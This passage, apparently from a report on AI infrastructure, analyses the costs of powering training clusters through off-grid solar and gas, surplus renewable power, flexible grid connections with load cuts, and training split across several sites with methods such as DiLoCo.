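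*AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) recommends a larger share of gas, 10%, for the same reason. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* (Baranko, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a system with 90% solar costs $23/MWh more than gas alone, while one with 44% solar costs about the same as gas. For the example cluster, the extra $23/MWh comes to $20 million a year, or three and a half days of computing. If the 90% solar system can start even a few weeks sooner, the owner recovers several years of the extra cost.

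pv magazine's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports that the same team found enough suitable land in the Southwest for 1,200 GW of such systems. Land is therefore unlikely to be the limit for any single company.

The generators still have to be big enough to run the whole cluster on a dark day, even if they rarely do. A mixed site therefore saves fuel but needs nearly as much generating equipment as a gas site, and it may face the same waiting lists. But because its generators run so little, it can use cheaper, less efficient ones.

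Newkirk and colleagues suggest studying mixed systems in future work but don't include them in their comparison, so their all-solar design is probably not the cheapest way to start within two years. Google and the developer Intersect, which Google's parent Alphabet has since bought, are already combining solar, batteries and gas at a data center in Texas, according to Electrical Contractor's *Where the Sun Shines*.

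### Running only on surplus power

Surplus renewable power costs almost nothing, but it is available only part of the time. In a study for the California nonprofit Next 10, Yu and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania examined whether a 20 MW data center in Fresno County, California, could run on it.

Fresno has a lot of solar power and too few power lines to carry it away. More than 70% of the renewable power California discards is lost to local congestion like this, and the rest to a statewide surplus. Around midday, the electricity price in Fresno often falls below zero while it stays high in the San Francisco Bay Area.

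Yu and colleagues simulated a week of work at the site, using records of jobs on Microsoft's cloud. They assumed the site could get 40% of the surplus power reported for the region. When it ran only on surplus power and dropped every job that arrived at other times, it completed 54% of the jobs, and its electricity cost per job fell by 90%. Adding a $12 million battery (10 MW, 40 MWh) raised the share of completed jobs to 78%.

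Even with the battery, the total cost per job was 21% higher than at a site running on grid power at all hours, because the building and servers stood idle part of the time. The penalty would probably be much larger for AI training, because its servers cost more. In the study, the servers for a 20 MW site cost $15 million to $60 million, or at most $3 million per megawatt. Iren is paying $29 million per megawatt for its AI servers.

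Running the example cluster only when power is free, 54% of hours, would save its whole electricity bill of $44 million a year. But the cluster would stand idle for the other 46% of hours, losing about $970 million of computing, and restarting the run every morning would cost another $22 million a year.

Leaving restarts aside, let $p$ be the ordinary electricity price, $e$ the energy a chip uses in an hour and $a$ the share of hours with free power. Running part-time pays only if the value of a GPU-hour is below

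$$V^* = \frac{p\,e}{1-a}$$

At $50/MWh and one kilowatt per chip, the limit is $0.05 / 0.46, or about $0.11. If the battery raised the share of hours to 78%, the limit would be about $0.23, excluding the cost of the battery, which would be roughly $60 million for the example cluster. An H100 at $2.40 is far above both limits.

The 54% is also optimistic for a whole year. Yu and colleagues find that California's surplus comes mainly between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., which is 29% of the day. The surplus is also heavily seasonal. From February to June 2025, the state discarded about 21,000 MWh of renewable power a day, but in other months the average is 1,000 to 2,000 MWh. The example cluster uses 2,400 MWh a day, so for more than half the year California's entire surplus could not keep it running around the clock.

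The surplus may not stay cheap either. Yu and colleagues warn that batteries, hydrogen plants and electric vehicle charging stations could move to the same places and raise the price.

### Chips and jobs that could run part-time

Very old chips can meet the limit. The limit for a V100, which uses less power, is about 8 cents, and the cheapest one listed rents for about 5 cents. The cheapest A100 rents for 13 cents, just above its limit of 11 cents, but it would meet the limit if ordinary power cost more than $60/MWh. Few A100s rent for as little as 13 cents.

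Consumer graphics cards are another possibility. *Green Distributed AI Training* (2025) proposes building small data centers next to wind and solar farms and running jobs that need only one card and can move to another site when local power runs out. Whether this is profitable depends on what the owner could earn by using the cards elsewhere. Bitcoin machines are better suited to intermittent power than any AI chip because they cost far less per megawatt.

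Surplus power suits only jobs that can wait, but not all of them. Wiesner, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows*, suggest that it could also be used for testing models, generating synthetic training data and regularly updating existing models. All of these can wait, but if they run on H100s, an idle hour costs as much as it would in any other job.

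Their own experiment shows how much hardware the approach needs. They trained a small language model with 561 million parameters at three sites with four A100s each. Each site ran only when records from California, Texas or South Australia indicated surplus power. The model was about as good as one trained without breaks, and 97% of the energy came from surplus periods. But the run took 14.6 hours with twelve chips available, compared with 17.8 hours for four chips running continuously. If one owner had bought all twelve, they would have been idle more than half the time. A fourth site, in Germany, had no surplus power during the test.

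The idea of computing with stranded power, meaning power that cannot reach customers, is older than the current AI boom. In a 2019 report, *Zero-carbon Cloud*, Andrew Chien and two colleagues described data centers that follow the supply of renewable energy. A year later, Zheng, Chien and Suh studied moving work between existing data centers to use power that would otherwise be wasted. Yu and colleagues also describe work by Kim and colleagues on where to put data centers that use stranded wind power in the western United States. These studies aimed to cut emissions and waste and to help the grid, but a project can achieve those aims and still lose money on its chips.

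More recent proposals focus on serving. *XWind* (2026) proposes putting small AI data centers at wind farms and sending each user's request to a site with enough wind. It counts more than 890 GW of large wind farms, running or under construction, within 50 milliseconds of Microsoft's data centers. Sending requests elsewhere keeps the service available when the wind drops at one farm, but the chips there are still idle.

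A site in Fresno could also use surplus power when it is available and buy from the grid the rest of the time. Yu and colleagues estimate that its tenants would pay about $85/MWh, compared with $95 in Silicon Valley. The example cluster would save $8.8 million a year at that price, with no loss of computing. The site would still need a full grid connection, so it may have to wait as long as any other site unless the utility offers a flexible connection.

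Most of Fresno's advantage comes from cheap land and construction. Building the 20 MW site there costs $94 million less than in Silicon Valley, while the cheaper electricity saves only $1.9 million a year.

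## Accepting power cuts in return for a faster grid connection

A utility grants a flexible connection sooner, or on better terms, because the customer has agreed to reduce its load at times. A training cluster might start a year or more earlier if its owner gives up some power on the hottest and coldest days. Electricity prices almost never justify pausing a training run, but an earlier start can be worth far more than the pauses cost.

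### Why grids have room outside peak hours

A grid has to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year, so much of its equipment is partly idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) looked at 22 American grid areas that serve 95% of the country's peak load. Average demand in these areas was 53% of the peak.

A utility studying a new connection request normally assumes that the customer will draw full power at all times, including the grid's busiest hour. Demand in that hour largely determines whether the grid needs new lines or bigger transformers, which are often the slowest and most expensive part of a connection. If the customer promises to use less power when the grid is busiest, the utility may be able to connect it before finishing the upgrades, or skip some of them. This could save substantial time, since some utilities report delays as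 long as seven to ten years for large users.

A flexible connection doesn't remove every delay, because the site still needs its own substation. Norris and colleagues cite waits of two to five years for transformers in 2024 and nearly three years for high-voltage circuit breakers in late 2023.

### How much new load would fit

The Norris study uses hourly demand from 2016 to 2024. For each area, the team took the highest summer demand and the highest winter demand over that period as the most the area could serve in each season. They then added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total went above the seasonal peak, they cut the new load by the excess.

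Let $D_t$ be the existing demand in hour $t$, $P$ the peak for that season and $N$ the new load. The reduction in that hour is

$$c_t = \max(0,\ D_t + N - P)$$

and the share of its yearly energy that the new load gives up is

$$r(N) = \frac{\sum_t c_t}{8{,}760\,N}$$

For each area, the team solved for the $N$ at which the average of $r$ over the nine years equals a chosen limit. The table adds up the results for all 22 areas. Its third column converts the energy given up into full hours without power.

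| Share of energy given up | New load that fits | Equivalent full hours off | Hours with any reduction | Average length of a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 438 | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Nearly 100 GW of new data centers would fit on the grid if they could reduce their power during 177 hours a year. E&E News' *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid* puts this at less than 44 hours, which would be right only if every reduction switched the new data centers off completely. Most of the reductions are partial, so the same energy savings are spread over more hours.

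At the 0.25% level, the average reduction is about a quarter of the new load. The new data centers could keep at least half their power in 73 of the 85 hours, and at least 90% in 24.

At the 0.5% level, PJM has room for 18 GW, Texas for 10 GW and California for 5 GW. Relative to their size, regions where demand is steadier through the busiest season have less room because less of their equipment stands idle.

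The study's biggest weakness is that it leaves out the limits of power lines. A data center could keep an area's total demand below its peak and still overload the line that serves its own town. Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate and warn against reading it as the amount of load that could connect without new lines. They also leave out the reserve power stations that grids keep beyond their highest past demand, so some areas may have more spare generating capacity than the table shows, but that doesn't help an owner who is waiting for a power line.

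New data centers also have to share the grid's spare capacity. If 76 GW connects, each data center gives up 0.25% of its energy. If another 22 GW follows, that rises to 0.5% for all of them, unless the newcomers take all the extra cuts. An owner who connects early should therefore ask for a contractual limit on total cuts per year.

### The bargain for the example cluster

If the example cluster gave up 0.25% of its energy, it would lose 2,190 MWh a year, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours. At $240,000 an hour, that would cost $5.3 million. In Norris and colleagues' simulation, however, the reductions are spread over about 50 events a year, so the cost depends on how the operator handles them.

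| Response | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 22 full hours off, ignoring restarts | $5.3 million |
| Power caps in the 73 milder hours, pauses in the other 12 | About $6 million |
| A complete pause in all 85 hours | About $23 million |

The estimate for power caps uses the speed losses that Emerald AI measured on dense models. Both estimates with pauses include 15 minutes for each restart. Idle machines still draw 30% of their normal power, so the operator would also have to switch off some servers in the few hours when pausing alone doesn't cut power enough.

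Connecting a year earlier yields up to $2.1 billion of computing, before costs. One extra day is worth $5.76 million, nearly the cost of a year of reductions under the middle option. Even if the owner paused the run in all 85 hours every year for 25 years, the total cost, discounted at 7%, would be about $270 million, or the value of seven weeks of computing.

A landlord that could have postponed buying its chips gains only the profit from the extra year. At the earlier estimate of $1.30 per GPU-hour, that profit is about $1.1 billion before electricity costs, which is still four times the cost of the most expensive response.

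The same owner would be right to refuse to pause when electricity prices are high. At $100/MWh, giving up 2,190 MWh saves only $219,000 a year, and pausing the example cluster breaks even only at $2,400 to $3,400/MWh. A connection that comes a year early is worth well above that, at about $38,000 for each megawatt-hour given up, even when its value is spread over 25 years of reductions.

The bargain also leaves a wide margin for error. If the obligation lasts seven years, the owner could lose about 1,250 full hours of computing a year, or 14% of the time, before the losses cancel out the one-year head start. For the landlord that gains only the profit, the limit is about 680 hours a year. But before accepting cuts on that scale, an owner should check whether temporary generators could provide the same head start for less.

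### What OpenAI and Google have agreed to

The largest published commitment by an AI developer is for a campus OpenAI plans to build in Effingham County, Georgia. Georgia Power (2026) expects the site to need about 3,200 MW. Under a 25-year agreement, OpenAI will reduce its use by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high, and the utility will be able to reduce the supply itself.

The arrangement has not yet been tested in a real emergency. According to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), the power will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032, and the company still has to work out the campus's design and financing.

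The maximum reduction is 31% of the campus's power. If the campus's chips were like those in the example cluster, each hour at that reduction would cost roughly $1.9 million with power caps, or $3.4 million if OpenAI instead paused enough chips to reach it. The yearly cost depends on the number of hours and the notice period, and neither company's announcement gives either. Both announcements describe the reductions as a way to protect other customers, and neither links them to an earlier connection date.

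In November 2026, OpenAI announced the Grid Protectors Program to extend this approach to its other campuses. Geman reports that OpenAI will agree with each utility on the size, speed and length of the reductions, and will publish the details for each campus as it settles them. Availability of 99.999%, known as "five nines", was never worth much for a training cluster. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that another large company had been "defending the five nines" a year earlier, but that he didn't think anyone still was.

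Google has agreements with several utilities to accept power cuts. These commitments totaled 1 GW across its long-term American energy contracts as of March 2026, according to Terrell (2026), *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*. Google had earlier reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in places such as Oregon, Nebraska and Taiwan. In August 2025, it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority that also cover machine-learning work.

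Machine-learning work includes small experiments and offline inference as well as frontier training, so Google can honor these agreements without stopping its most important training run. OpenAI can do the same in Georgia if the campus has enough other work to slow down.

### The rules in Texas, the Great Plains and PJM

Texas has made some load reductions compulsory. Its Senate Bill 6 applies to new users of 75 MW or more, so it would cover the example cluster. Sites that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency, before or during rolling blackouts. The operator can also tell sites with enough backup generation to run it or reduce their load. The bill became law in June 2025 and is in force, and the state's utility commission is responsible for the detailed rules.

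The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, offers faster connection more explicitly. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes two SPP schemes that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, approved in 2026. One, approved in January, sets a 90-day target for deciding on a large user's connection. The other, approved in June, gives the user interruptible service while the necessary upgrades are built, for up to seven years, which could cover the whole working life of a cluster's first set of chips.

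Norris and colleagues estimate that PJM has the most room, but its rules are the least settled. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create three new kinds of transmission service for data centers built next to a power station. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that one of them lets a data center start on interruptible power and keep it until the upgrades are complete. But according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, the power station can't withdraw its existing capacity from the grid until the upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and its owner has to pay for them. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) describes FERC's June 2026 order that PJM revise its rules further.

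PJM also proposed a broader bargain in August 2026. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains that large users could have connected without securing enough new generation to cover their demand. In a shortage, PJM would have cut the uncovered part of their load before turning to the customers it already pays to reduce demand. PJM's *Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) applied this to sites of 50 MW or more and counted any load not in service by June 2027 as new.

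On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). The decision leaves power cuts to data centers largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A permitting bill before the Senate would explicitly allow states to require data centers to limit their power use at times as a condition of grid service.

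On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for large users. It listed five areas for reform, including new transmission services for users that can reduce their load. *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that David LaCerte of FERC warned that the agency will dictate solutions if the operators fail to act.

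The operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM proposes studying new users and new power stations together in a one-year review, while others focus on flexible loads, clearer costs, and users that bring their own generation (*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, Howland, 2026). Because these are still proposals, an owner signing a contract now can't rely on them.

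The orders also leave out much of the country. White & Case notes that they apply only to the regional operators, but FERC has kept open a separate proceeding that could cover other areas. Georgia is not served by a regional operator, so OpenAI's terms there depend on its contract and the state's utility commission. Most of Texas is outside FERC's authority over transmission.

### Will the computing really stop?

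Running on-site generators is often cheaper than slowing the chips. If diesel fuel costs about $300 per megawatt-hour of electricity, the example cluster's owner would spend about $660,000 a year to replace 2,190 MWh. That is roughly a ninth of the cost of capping and pausing the run, so an owner that already has generators and permission to use them this way will run them instead.

Batteries are harder to justify for this purpose alone. At the price Yu and colleagues used in their Fresno study, a 100 MW battery that lasts four hours would cost about $120 million, or $13 million a year over 15 years at 7% interest. That is about twice the cost of capping and pausing. The owner may want a battery anyway, to smooth power swings or cover short outages.

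The grid gets the same relief whether a site pauses training or switches to its own generators, and Norris and colleagues count on-site generation as a load reduction. A site is most likely to pause if it has no backup generators or if pollution rules limit their use.

### Will owners keep their promises?

The owner gets the faster connection first but has to cut its power use on request for years afterwards. Once the example cluster is running, ignoring a request to pause saves $240,000 of computing an hour. Paying a fine and continuing to train would therefore be cheaper than pausing unless the fine exceeded roughly $3,400 for each megawatt-hour the owner failed to give up, or more for newer chips.

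A utility that controls the supply, as Georgia Power will, doesn't have to rely on fines. Texas requires equipment for the same purpose. OpenAI has also promised that an independent firm will conduct a yearly public audit of its commitments in Effingham County, but an audit can only identify a failure after it has happened.

Data centers have rarely joined older programs that pay electricity customers to reduce load. Norris and colleagues attribute this partly to payments too small to make up for the lost work and partly to contracts that guarantee service to the data centers' own customers. A faster connection deals with the first problem much better than the second. A developer training its own model has no outside customer for the run, so it may be freer to accept power cuts.

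### Who pays for the upgrades?

A flexible connection may only postpone the need for new lines and substations, and other customers could end up paying for them. Norris and colleagues cite figures from Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility, in which large users had paid 8.2% of their connection costs and customers in general had paid the rest. Consumer advocates from five states complained in July 2026 that FERC's order to PJM did not address how such costs are divided (*FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, Howland, 2026).

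OpenAI argues that data centers can benefit other customers by spreading the fixed costs of the grid over more electricity sales. That is plausible if the data center pays for its own connection and doesn't raise peak demand. OpenAI has promised to pay the full cost of the infrastructure and service for its Georgia campus. An inflexible data center that adds to peak demand could leave other customers worse off.

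Some utilities now protect themselves with separate agreements. Orrick lists several in Pennsylvania and Illinois that include financial security, payments if the data center uses less power than planned, and termination fees. The security often equals ten years of expected energy costs. For the example cluster at $50/MWh, that would be about $440 million, though the owner loses the money only if it breaks the agreement. FERC commissioner Judy Chang has cautioned that deals negotiated one by one may not be enough to protect other customers.

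### Could flexibility raise emissions?

*Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025), an MIT study, simulates the power systems of Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the West in 2030, with data centers able to shift up to 20% of their load by up to 24 hours. The model minimizes total cost by varying which power stations are built, retired and run.

Flexibility lowered that cost in every scenario, by as much as 5% in Texas. It cut carbon dioxide emissions by up to 40% in Texas but raised them by as much as 3% in the Mid-Atlantic and the West.

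In the model, wind and solar supply about 54% of electricity in Texas, so data centers there often move work into hours when renewable power is plentiful. Wind and solar supply only 22% in the Mid-Atlantic. Once data centers there have used the available renewable power, they move more work into hours when coal plants have spare capacity. With full flexibility, the coal plants' average output rises from 50% to 59% of capacity. When Knittel and colleagues made renewables 30% more expensive in the Texas model, the renewable share fell to 21% and flexibility no longer reduced emissions.

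The increase of up to 3% is a poor estimate of what a flexible connection for a training cluster would do. The model moves work whenever doing so makes the whole power system cheaper, whereas the cluster would give up power during about 85 hours a year. A training run also has no spare chips on which to catch up later, so its owner would have little reason to shift work every day.

The extra electricity use probably matters more. In the same study, data center growth by 2030 raises yearly emissions by 20% in the Mid-Atlantic, 24% in the West and 58% in Texas without any flexibility. If a flexible connection lets a cluster start a year earlier, the grid must supply up to 876,000 MWh more that year. The resulting emissions depend on which power stations supply that electricity, and any diesel generators that run during the reductions add local air pollution.

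### When data centers drop off without warning

More than 3 GW of data center load disappeared from the grid in an incident in Virginia. Owens (2026) cites it in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* to argue for new reliability rules. A grid operator may welcome a 3 GW reduction on a hot afternoon if it requested one. But when the same load disappears unexpectedly, power stations produce too much electricity, and voltage and frequency rise until the stations can reduce their output.

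A smaller event in July 2024 shows how this can happen. A fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused several brief voltage dips. Protective equipment at about 60 data centers switched them to backup power, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid almost at once. This protected the computers at each site, but the combined drop in demand created a new problem for the grid. Operators had to reconnect many of the sites by hand, so the load returned slowly.

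NERC, the organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, investigated the 2024 event. In September 2025 it sent grid companies non-binding recommendations for connecting and operating large loads. In August 2026, after the 3 GW loss, Owens argued that policymakers still paid too little attention to how data centers behave on the grid and shouldn't deal only with their costs. In its June orders, FERC did ask the regional operators to address operating requirements for large users.

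The usual remedy is a ride-through requirement, under which a site must stay connected through voltage dips of a specified depth and length. Batteries inside the data center can keep the chips running during a dip, but the site's controls must also return the load to the grid smoothly instead of leaving it on backup power. A flexible connection also needs a limit on how fast the site makes planned reductions, because a training run that stops without ramping down sheds most of its load at once.

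## Splitting one training run across several sites

An owner can also get power sooner by asking each utility for less. Few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer, but many can supply a few hundred megawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites John Ketchum, head of the utility NextEra, who said some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of this size are outgrowing single data centers and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to link different regions.

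The example cluster needs only 100 MW, so one site can usually hold it. Splitting it across four 25 MW sites would still make sense if they could start sooner, since each month of delay costs $175 million. But the grid doesn't always have room for even a small site. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) describes a model of a 25 MW site near Houston where the grid had spare capacity at night but almost none on summer afternoons.

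### How several sites train one model

The usual way to split a run is data parallelism, in which every site holds the whole model and works on different data. Each step goes like this:

1. All sites start with identical copies of the model.
2. The operator divides the next batch of text among them in proportion to their computing capacity.
3. Each site computes a gradient, which is the set of corrections that its share of the batch implies.
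4. The sites exchange their gradients and combine them.
5. Every site applies the combined gradient, so the copies are identical again.

If site $i$ processes $b_i$ of the $b$ tokens (pieces of text) in the batch and computes the gradient $g_i$, the combined gradient is

$$g = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{b}\, g_i$$

Apart from rounding, this is the gradient a single large site would have computed from the whole batch. Splitting the run this way therefore doesn't make the model worse, but it can slow training, because the chips may have to wait while the sites exchange gradients.

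The amount of data sent in each exchange depends on the size of the model, not the batch. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, which makes it easier to train across distant sites. Epoch AI's design also divides the model itself among chips, but only within each site, because this requires much more frequent communication.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI studied whether 23 sites in the eastern United States could train one model together. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fiber would connect the sites in a ring. Together they would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs and train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. The training run would use about 100 times as much computing as xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run at the time.

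Epoch AI allows synchronization to add at most 5% to the time spent computing. The sums are as follows:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of batches | 2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per batch | 100 days / 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Limit for synchronization | 5% of about 5 seconds | 250 ms |
| Propagation delay | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 24 ms |
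| Time to send the gradients | 72 trillion × 16 bits / 6 petabits per second | 192 ms |
| Total synchronization time | 24 ms + 192 ms | 216 ms |

The total is within the limit and would add about four and a half days to the run. A petabit is a million gigabits, and 6 petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Meta plans a transatlantic cable in the petabit class, which *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026) calls the first of its kind. On land, a company can put more fibers in the same trench.

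The fiber would cost about $290 million, nearly all of it for digging, and the network switches would cost about $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the buildings.

These sums are correct, but they leave out the optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. The design sends 800 gigabits per second on each channel, so each link needs 7,500 channels, each with a transceiver at both ends. The 23 links would need 345,000 transceivers in total. At $5,000 to $10,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion, several times the estimated price of the whole network.

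Epoch AI's estimate of $500 to $1,000 per kilometer for amplifiers also looks low for a cable with about 120 pairs of fibers. If that were the price per pair, amplifiers would cost roughly $300 million to $600 million. Even so, the network would cost less than 2% of the roughly $240 billion needed for the buildings and servers. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, present a switch with twice the capacity of the model Epoch AI priced, but newer switches hardly change the total because switches were already a small part of the cost.

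### The assumptions that matter most

The design depends most on the batch size. Let $d$ be the propagation delay, $N$ the number of parameters, $B$ the bandwidth, $T$ the time spent computing, $b$ the batch size and $D$ the total number of training tokens. The share of extra time is

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{d + 16N/B}{T\,b/D}$$

With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the slowdown is 4.5%. Epoch AI got this batch size by extrapolating from research in which the largest useful batch grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. The model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, each would take only 0.27 seconds to compute, and the run would take nearly 80% longer. More bandwidth could not bring the slowdown under 5%, because the propagation delay alone would add 9%.

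DeepSeek-V3 trained on far less data, though. Scaling its batch size by the square-root rule gives about 730 million tokens for Epoch AI's run and a slowdown of 7%. The design would therefore still work if the estimate were somewhat too high, but not if batches had to stay near the size DeepSeek used.

Doubling the number of parameters nearly doubles the synchronization time. The owner can compensate with more fiber, and at these prices should probably buy more anyway. Doubling the bandwidth would cut the slowdown from 4.5% to 2.5%, and 2% of $240 billion in buildings and servers is $4.8 billion. Epoch AI also assumes that the chips do nothing during synchronization, which is pessimistic because they could start sending some of the gradients while still computing the rest.

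The power supply is less certain than the network. The 23 gas plants have 10,031 MW of spare capacity in total, which leaves almost no margin. That figure is an average over the year, and much less would be available at peak demand. Epoch AI presents the plants as an indication of where power might be available and doesn't expect these particular plants to supply it. In two cases, two plants are within about a kilometer of each other, so the 23 plants are in only 21 separate places.

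### The cost of linking four smaller sites

The example cluster would need a much smaller network. If four sites trained a trillion-parameter model at 20 seconds per step, they would send at most 16 terabits in each direction over each link per step. One pair of fibers in Epoch AI's design carries 51.2 terabits per second, so the transfer would take about 0.3 seconds, or 1.6% of a step. If the chips had to wait for each transfer, the lost computing would be worth $33 million a year.

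Laying 1,000 km of new cable would cost about $53 million at Epoch AI's price for digging. Together, the cable and the first year's slowdown would cost about half as much as a month's delay. An owner who can start even a few months sooner by splitting the cluster should therefore consider it, provided the fiber is ready in time.

### Exchanging results less often

Without a dedicated cable, the sites can let their copies of the model drift apart for a while. In DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, each site trains alone for $H$ steps before it sends anything. Let $\theta$ be the model's numbers at the last exchange and $\theta_m$ the numbers at site $m$ after $H$ steps. With $M$ sites, the average change is

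$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m)$$

DiLoCo treats $\Delta$ as a gradient and applies it with momentum, which carries over part of the previous update. This works better than simply averaging the sites' models. Because the sites sync only once every $H$ steps, the total data sent falls by a factor of $H$. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at different times, so the link never has to carry the whole model at once and the chips can keep working during transfers.

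*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation of eight data centers in which Google's latest version of DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed.

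The finished model may be worse, though, because the sites no longer compute the same gradient as a single large site would. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. If each doubling of the number of sites cuts useful computing by the same factor, four sites would lose about 24% of it. For the example cluster, that is about $500 million a year, far more than the cost of a cable.

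The estimate comes from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, in which Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) conclude that DiLoCo's performance improves predictably with model size. Google's later results show hardly any loss in performance. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using eight separate groups of chips. It averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for a model trained the ordinary way. After further training, it scored lower than that model on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on mathematics (35.4 against 23.8), so small differences on any one test don't mean much.

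Other groups report mixed results. Lorica reports that the company Core Automation trained a model with about 32 billion parameters in the United States and Asia, with slightly better results than its baseline. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* describes a small run across three supercomputers that lost only 6% of its time to communication but produced a clearly worse model. *AutoLoCo* (2026) also finds a gap between DiLoCo and synchronization at every step. The largest of these models has 107 billion parameters and was trained with a DiLoCo variant called DiLoCoX, but the company 0G describes that run as a proof of concept with only 4,000 steps on a simulated connection.

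In the table, loss and perplexity both measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Run | Parameters | Connection | Low-communication result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 billion | Eight groups of chips | 69.8% on text tests | 70.1% |
| Core Automation | 32 billion | 25 gigabits per second | Slightly better | Baseline |
| Three supercomputers | Small | Exchange every 1,000 steps | Perplexity 34.7 | 28.2 |
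| DiLoCo in *AutoLoCo* | Not comparable | 100 exchanges in the run | Loss 2.80 | 2.72 |
| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | 1 gigabit per second, simulated | Loss 7.7% higher | Baseline |

The runs used different models and methods, so the table can't show which version of DiLoCo is best. Google's evidence is the strongest because Google trained on the most data and tuned the method carefully, but the models it used were still far smaller than frontier models.

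Some groups go further and train over the public internet on computers that belong to many owners. One such project, Covenant-72B, produced a model with 72 billion parameters. At the end of 2025, the largest completed runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train this way because they can afford more efficient data centers.

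### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at each problem and a program scores them. The training chips then adjust the model to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the computing, and it is the same kind of computing as offline inference.

Each attempt is independent, so the sites that generate them don't have to exchange gradients. They receive a new copy of the model from time to time and send back text. They can keep working with a copy that is two to five updates old while the new one arrives.

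Sending a new copy of a trillion-parameter model over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. Sending back a billion tokens of attempts takes less than a second. Pretraining over the same connection would require sending 16 terabits after every 20-second step, so the chips would spend nearly 90% of their time waiting.

Prime Intellect tested this on INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines generated attempts over the internet, using about four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model. At the same ratio, the example cluster would need only 20 MW at the training site and could put the other 80 MW wherever power was available. But Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place, so a single site may still be easier for a company that can get enough chips together.

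### What happens when one site loses power

If a training run is split across sites that train in lockstep and can't continue without one another, a power cut at any site stops the whole run. If each of the $n$ sites has power for a share $a$ of the time, and outages are independent, the run can proceed for only $a^n$ of the time.

At 99% availability, four sites running in lockstep would all have power 96.1% of the time. The outages would cost the example cluster $83 million a year in lost computing, compared with $21 million at one site with the same availability. Epoch AI's 23 sites would all have power only 79% of the time, and each would need 99.9% availability to raise that to 98%.

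The owner can avoid most of this loss by letting the other sites continue. In data parallelism, every site has a full copy of the model, so the software can drop a site that has shut down and divide the next batch among the rest. Meta's system already does something similar with groups of chips on one campus.

The table shows the estimated cost of an unplanned four-hour outage at one of the example cluster's four sites. The estimate assumes that the site takes 15 minutes to restart and that dropping it stalls the others for three minutes, as in Meta's system.

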